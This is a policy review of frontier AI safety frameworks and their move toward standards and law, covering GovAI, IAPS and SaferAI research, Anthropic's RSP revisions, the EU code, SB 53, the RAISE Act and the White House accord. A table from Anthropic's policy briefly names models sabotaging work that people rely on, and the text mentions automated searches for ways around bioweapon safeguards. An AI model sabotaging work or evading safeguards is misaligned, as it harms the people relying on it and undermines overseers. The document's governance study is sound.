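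2. It maps the paths from a model's abilities to harm, and uses the map to help choose capability thresholds and safeguards that should keep the risk below that level.
3. It relies mainly on the capability thresholds when it decides whether to train or release a model.

The estimates should inform these decisions without determining them. For instance, a company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more thorough tests, if an estimate exceeds the limit. Companies would still have an incentive to produce low estimates. As one remedy, the GovAI researchers suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, so that no single assessor controls the overall estimate. This makes manipulation harder, but errors at each stage can still multiply.

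This proposal is more workable than using the tolerances as strict limits. Even a rough estimate would show whether a company was treating a cyber risk much more leniently than a biological one. Stating the limit in advance would also make it harder for the company to decide, after seeing the results, that the risk was acceptable.

### Who should choose the limit?

Anderson-Samways and colleagues proposed that a government body, such as the UK's technology department or NIST, or an industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum, should eventually standardise the thresholds, rather than leaving each company to set its own. Evaluators could then agree more easily on whether a model had crossed one. Shared thresholds would also matter in a race between companies, since one developer's strict limit may do little good if its rivals ignore it.

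This partly conflicts with GovAI's advice, in the handbook chapter of the same year, to keep requirements general while safety practices are immature. A limit on risk conflicts with that advice less than a list of tests would, because a regulator could set the acceptable level of harm and let companies find their own ways to stay below it. Koessler and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the limit could stay in place while safety methods improved. But the IAPS researchers wanted a standard to "operationalise" the thresholds by linking them to particular abilities and test results, which is the kind of detail GovAI thought premature.

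Researchers also disagree about how to choose the number. The IAPS proposal borrows it from other industries, as most regulators have done. Koessler and colleagues at GovAI doubt that this will be enough for AI, because its benefits may not resemble those of any existing industry. They think a systematic comparison of costs and benefits may be necessary. Maritime regulators have tried one, using company revenue to measure benefit, but for AI that could leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have the most legitimacy to choose the number, though they encourage companies to start experimenting in the meantime.

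### From a grading rubric to 65 criteria

A limit on risk covers only part of a framework. Alaga and colleagues wanted outsiders to judge the whole document, and proposed seven criteria:

- **Credibility:** would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it?
- **Robustness:** does it allow for surprises and failed safeguards?
- **Feasibility:** how hard are the commitments to meet?
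- **Compliance:** how likely is the company to meet them?
- **Empowerment:** do the responsible staff have enough resources and independence?
- **Transparency:** can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them?
- **External scrutiny:** do independent experts review the framework and how the company applies it?

Twenty-one indicators make the criteria more concrete. Under robustness, for example, a grader would check for safety margins and overlapping safeguards. Each criterion gets a grade from A, the "gold standard", to F. Experts could grade a framework through a survey, or through a Delphi study, in which they compare their reasons and then revise their answers. Auditors with access to confidential information could also grade it.

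Grades under the rubric depend heavily on the grader's judgment. Two experts may disagree about whether a framework deserves a C or a D for credibility, and a company cannot tell from a poor grade which commitment to add. Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade because good marks for transparency should not make up for a plan that would not work. The grades in their paper are for five imaginary frameworks, so they are not evidence about real companies. Stelling and colleagues later listed the paper among those that propose criteria without applying them.

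Their own study, for the non-profit SaferAI, graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it copied the best provision any of the twelve had on each criterion.

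| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Anthropic's fall from 82% in 2023 to 34% in the SaferAI study does not mean its policy got worse, because the two studies used different yardsticks. The Leverhulme reviewers used a broad list of practices written for AI companies, while SaferAI used a deliberately demanding standard and gave low marks for phrases such as "may consider". The choice of yardstick also affects the ranking. Meta was 27 points behind Google DeepMind in 2023 but one point ahead in the SaferAI study, largely because its framework described threats and monitoring in more detail. The SaferAI researchers checked whether companies had made commitments, but could not tell whether those commitments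 would work. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

The results roughly show what became of the IAPS recommendations. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, and to commission outside compliance reviews about once a year. These commitments partly closed two of the gaps from 2024. The gap over thresholds remained, as none of the twelve companies defined its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not state what probability of such harm it would accept.

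For someone drafting a standard, the differences between the areas in the table are more useful than the ranking. A standard could now require a board committee for risk, a named risk officer or a plan for outside audits, because some companies already have these arrangements and other industries have long used them. Even the best provisions for risk analysis scored poorly, and Stelling and colleagues think this may be because good methods do not exist yet. GovAI's warning against setting detailed requirements early is therefore much more persuasive for risk estimates than for governance.

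### What frameworks and existing standards each lack

Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, without giving scores. Their memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, including ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and a standard for medical devices.

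Ziosi and colleagues find the familiar gap between test results and levels of risk, and add that companies rarely explain why they chose a threshold or how uncertain they are about it. Companies may also assign the same level number to different dangers without showing that the risks are equal. At Anthropic, for instance, a reader could not tell whether level 4 for chemical and biological weapons was as serious as level 4 for AI research. Most companies start from a fixed list of dangers, whereas the standards call for a systematic search for new ones.

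The international standards have different gaps. They are designed for AI systems with a particular purpose. A company following ISO 31000 begins by describing the setting in which it will use the system, but a general-purpose model has no single setting. The standards also give little guidance on practices that AI companies have developed, such as quick tests that trigger a deeper evaluation, or attempts by outsiders to break a model's safeguards. ISO reviews its standards every five years, which is slow for this field.

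Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two in future standards. Companies would have to justify their thresholds and tie them to both likelihood and severity. They would assess the risk before and after adding safeguards, and explain how they weigh the remaining risk against the benefits. The standards would also specify when companies must involve outside experts, and would separate the managers who handle risk from the people who oversee them. Most of these requirements would make companies explain their methods without forcing them all to use the same test. They are a plausible compromise between GovAI's general duties and the numerical thresholds that IAPS wanted.

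The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it may seem, because several of them share authors. Siméon Campos of SaferAI, for example, is an author of both the Oxford memo and the SaferAI scoring, and led the earlier work that the scoring criteria are based on.

### Checking whether companies keep their promises

All these comparisons are based on what companies have written. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that independent reviewers check whether a company follows its own framework. This is separate from an adequacy review, in which experts judge whether the framework itself is good enough.

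In the least thorough version, a big accounting firm would look at public documents and organisation charts. The company would announce that a review had happened, but would not have to delay any work if the result was bad. In the most thorough version, accountants and technical experts would review the company every year, with access to staff, internal records and technical systems. The company would publish a summary and hold back certain releases until it had fixed failures in key areas.

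Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance, partly because employees may tell an outsider about problems they have not raised with management. Reviews would also give rivals some evidence that a competitor was keeping its commitments, which could ease the pressure to rush. But a reviewer might leak secrets or wrongly reassure the public, and a small company might be unable to afford a review. The cheapest version seems hardly worth having, since the public would learn almost nothing from it and the company could carry on as before.

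Even a thorough reviewer needs something definite to check. If a company has promised only to take "appropriate" measures, almost anything might count as compliance. Homewood and colleagues suggest translating each promise into specific controls, which the reviewer can then test by sampling. But if the company writes the controls, it also decides how demanding the review will be. Anthropic and G42 had both committed to outside reviews by May 2025, but Anthropic limited its review to whether it had followed its procedures, leaving out whether they had kept the risk down.

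## Have company frameworks become standards or law since?

Legislators have since begun to do part of the work of holding companies to their frameworks. The European Union, California and New York have adopted rules built around the kind of document Anthropic first published in 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an early 2026 GovAI blog post by Williams and Freund, describes company frameworks as a foundation for all three sets of rules. Formal standards have developed more slowly, and Anthropic has meanwhile loosened the policy that many other companies copied.

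### The EU code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In July 2025 the European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in less than a year. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models. A company that signs the chapter must write a safety framework and give the Commission's AI Office access to it. The framework must set out tiers of risk and their safeguards, how the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, who is responsible for managing it, and when the company expects its models to reach a higher tier. Before releasing a model, the company must send the AI Office a report that applies the framework to that model.

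The code covers more risks than most company policies did. Bengio and colleagues found that company frameworks concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. Signatories of the code must also assess the risk that a model will manipulate people on a large scale, and look for systemic risks that the code does not list. In most cases they must also bring in independent evaluators.

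California's SB 53 requires a framework from developers that earn over $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the figure GovAI's white paper had suggested. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. Another is how the developer takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice. If a formal standard for frontier AI appears, developers will therefore have to explain how they address it, though they won't have to follow it. GovAI had some contact with the thinking behind the law through its researcher Markus Anderljung, who reviewed a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Reuel, Spence and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the state's governor.

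New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The version legislators passed that June would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's law. But New York requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days California usually allows.

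| | EU code and AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The Commission's AI Office | The state's Attorney General, while its emergency office receives reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, while the Attorney General can sue |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
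| Enforcement starts | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| What the rules fix | The framework's parts, four risks to assess and the steps of assessment | The topics a framework must cover | The topics a framework must cover |

The EU can fine a company for breaking the AI Act, but not for declining to sign the code, which is voluntary. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements. For models already on the market in August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which may matter more to the company than a fine.

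For a developer that earns $500 million a year, California's maximum fine for a single violation is 0.2% of revenue, so the fine works mainly by embarrassing the company.

The EU code comes closest to specifying what a framework must contain, but each company still proposes its own risk tiers and definition of acceptable risk. California and New York require a framework and leave most of its substance to the developer, which is roughly the general duty that Schuett and colleagues recommended in 2024. They also wanted a regulator with the skill to judge whether a framework was good enough, but California has not given anyone that job. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own commitments, which gives developers a reason to promise less in the first place. A developer may also weaken its commitments if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

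### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the public commitment to hold back dangerous models until adequate safeguards were in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, omits it. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will promote the industry-wide measures but doesn't promise to follow them if others don't.

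Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps this division. In simplified form, it looks like this:

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | What it recommends for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its current ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
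| Replace scarce experts in developing new weapons of this kind | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses, and brief policymakers on the likeliest threats | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security against theft by states |
| Sabotage important work in which people rely on it | Report on the model's behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that the model will not carry out sabotage that leads towards a catastrophe |
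| Automate or greatly speed up top-level research | Pursue ambitious security research, log critical AI development and publish the findings | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed users, malicious staff and the model itself |

Under the old policy, for example, Anthropic would have had to protect the weights of some future models against theft by states. The revised policy lists that level of protection only as a recommendation. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but weakened its promises about later models.

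Anthropic justifies the change with a collective-action argument. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all frontier developers do. If one pauses to build safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The pause could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

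The reasoning is sound if its forecast about competitors is right, but that forecast comes from a company that would lose money by pausing. IAPS had made a similar point about strict limits that rivals ignore. Anthropic's second reason may be stronger. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a halt, so the company had an incentive not to declare it.

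Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options if it could not build adequate safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the commitment but use the old policy's escape clause about competitors, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

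They still saw a drawback. A pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and it might have pushed governments to act. A report in which Anthropic concludes that the risk is too high but releases the model anyway would not have the same effect. Some people also lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the old commitment was firmer than it was.

In place of the commitment, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The reports cover the overall level of risk and the reasons for going ahead, including for some models the company uses only internally. Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier developer that explained its decisions in such a structured way. Their main objection was that Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave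 out. Anthropic has since judged one goal complete, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. In October 2026, ahead of schedule, it declared the goal met after building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons misuse and testing that system against the results of its own bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses.

Later versions have added some outside checking. Version 3.2, released in April 2026, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, request external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The thresholds have also kept changing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to two of them since the previous report, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons.

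Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. The worry was reasonable because many of them had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. But Anthropic also added a promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is comparable.

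They also argued that a company with a collective-action problem should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic has moved in that direction. In the July version of its policy, it says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are adequate. Until then, standards bodies and auditors might do this voluntarily. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation on risk assessment, auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and the overall pace of development.

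Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. So a company may hold models back even when its policy doesn't oblige it to. But outsiders can't hold Anthropic to the pause, because it may end the pause whenever it chooses.

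Anthropic has also separated its voluntary policy from its legal duties. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations, and it uses separate documents for requirements that differ from the voluntary policy. This makes sense for a company that wants to revise its policy often, but outsiders have to read more than one document to learn both what Anthropic intends and what the law can make it do.

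The revision supports arguments both for and against turning frameworks into standards. Williams and Freund think that frameworks must change as models do, and that the industry should not settle too early on one approach. Version 2.2 lasted nine months, and a standard copied from it would have required companies to plan safeguards for two levels beyond their current models, a practice that Anthropic then abandoned as too rigid. But Anthropic could abandon it so easily only because it had set the rule itself.

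### The White House accord

In the US, the first agreement on outside audits across several leading companies came from the White House. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has four layers:

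1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, gives the timetable. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

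This is a real advance on the frameworks of 2025, few of which committed a company to any outside review. But the standards are internal, and the published wording does not require the six companies to adopt the same ones, so each auditor may check a different list. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that it is also not settled who will check the auditors. The question is fair, though Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of assessment and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do it.

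The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that AI companies kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, doing best on labelling AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. GovAI's researchers proposed the same sequence in 2023, but neither they nor the accord gave a test for when to take the next step.

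### Standards bodies and safety institutes

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee. By August 2024 the committee had published 31 and was working on 35 more, according to Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*. Standards bodies had mostly worked on shared vocabulary and general guidance for all kinds of AI. A company can be certified under one of the committee's standards, ISO/IEC 42001, for how it manages AI, but the standard does not set capability thresholds.

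The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were supposed to supply standards for the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. They fell so far behind that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules. The experts who wrote the code of practice for general-purpose models worked much faster, partly because they did not need the agreement of national standards organisations.

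NIST has a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In a 2024 plan, it listed testing methods and incident response among the topics ready for standards, but thought ways of explaining a model's decisions needed more basic research first. This fits GovAI's view that some requirements could be made specific well before others.

Fort proposed that AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries had set up to study and test advanced AI, should help with the writing. They combined technical skill with public authority, and they had contacts both in industry and abroad. Fort described three ways to organise the work:

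- **A group of allied governments**, such as those that signed a declaration at the Seoul summit, could move quickly and agree on safety thresholds. Other countries, China above all, might reject the result.
- **The US and China**, perhaps with those allies, could agree on basic procedures such as plans for responding to incidents, if they trusted each other enough to negotiate.
- **The ISO/IEC committee** could use the institutes as advisers. It has the widest membership, but it works slowly and charges for most of its standards.

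Fort saw these as complementary, since the allied group would send its finished standards to ISO/IEC. The proposal was sensible about speed, but it needed governments to give most of the institutes a new mandate and more staff. Britain and the US instead renamed theirs in 2025 and put more emphasis on security. The American institute is part of NIST and is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Even so, the main requirements for frontier developers since 2024 have come from the Commission's experts and state legislatures.

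### What a standard needs besides a text

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argued in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* (June 2025) that governing frontier AI takes standards, incentives to follow them, and evidence that companies have done so. If ISO published a good standard for safety frameworks, companies would still need a reason to follow it, and outsiders would need a way to tell whether they had. Brundage uses "standards" broadly, for any detailed and agreed account of what counts as safe enough. A formal technical standard might not qualify, because few people read some of them and many are behind a paywall.

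Brundage would prefer a federal law that fines companies for violations but also encourages them to report mistakes honestly. Insurers could also charge less to companies that meet a higher standard, and government departments could refuse to buy from those that don't. Several independent sources of pressure would make it harder for the industry to capture the system. RAND, an American research organisation, has outlined similar options for AI security, from government-enforced standards to an industry consortium that certifies its members.

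The evidence could come from company disclosures, outside assessors and protected whistleblowers. All three are useful because a company can't publish everything, an assessor sees only what the company shows, and an employee may know what both have missed. Strong protection also makes an absence of reports more informative, because staff who knew of a serious violation would be more likely to report it.

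By this measure the EU has gone furthest, with an agreed text, large fines and reports to a regulator. The White House accord provides for some evidence through its auditors, but has no common standard or penalty. A later report led by Brundage (2026) found that outsiders still lacked reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims were accurate or their practices met relevant standards, whereas financial accounts and consumer products get more rigorous checks.

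Some developers now support a federal law of the kind Brundage wanted, though with conditions of their own. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed writing the California and New York laws and a similar Illinois bill into federal law and barring states from setting their own rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank. OpenAI also wanted a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls for institutions that can update standards over time. This matters because if Congress adopted today's state requirements and blocked new ones without giving the center enough power to revise them, developers would have to publish a framework, but the government would have no easy way to ask for a better one.
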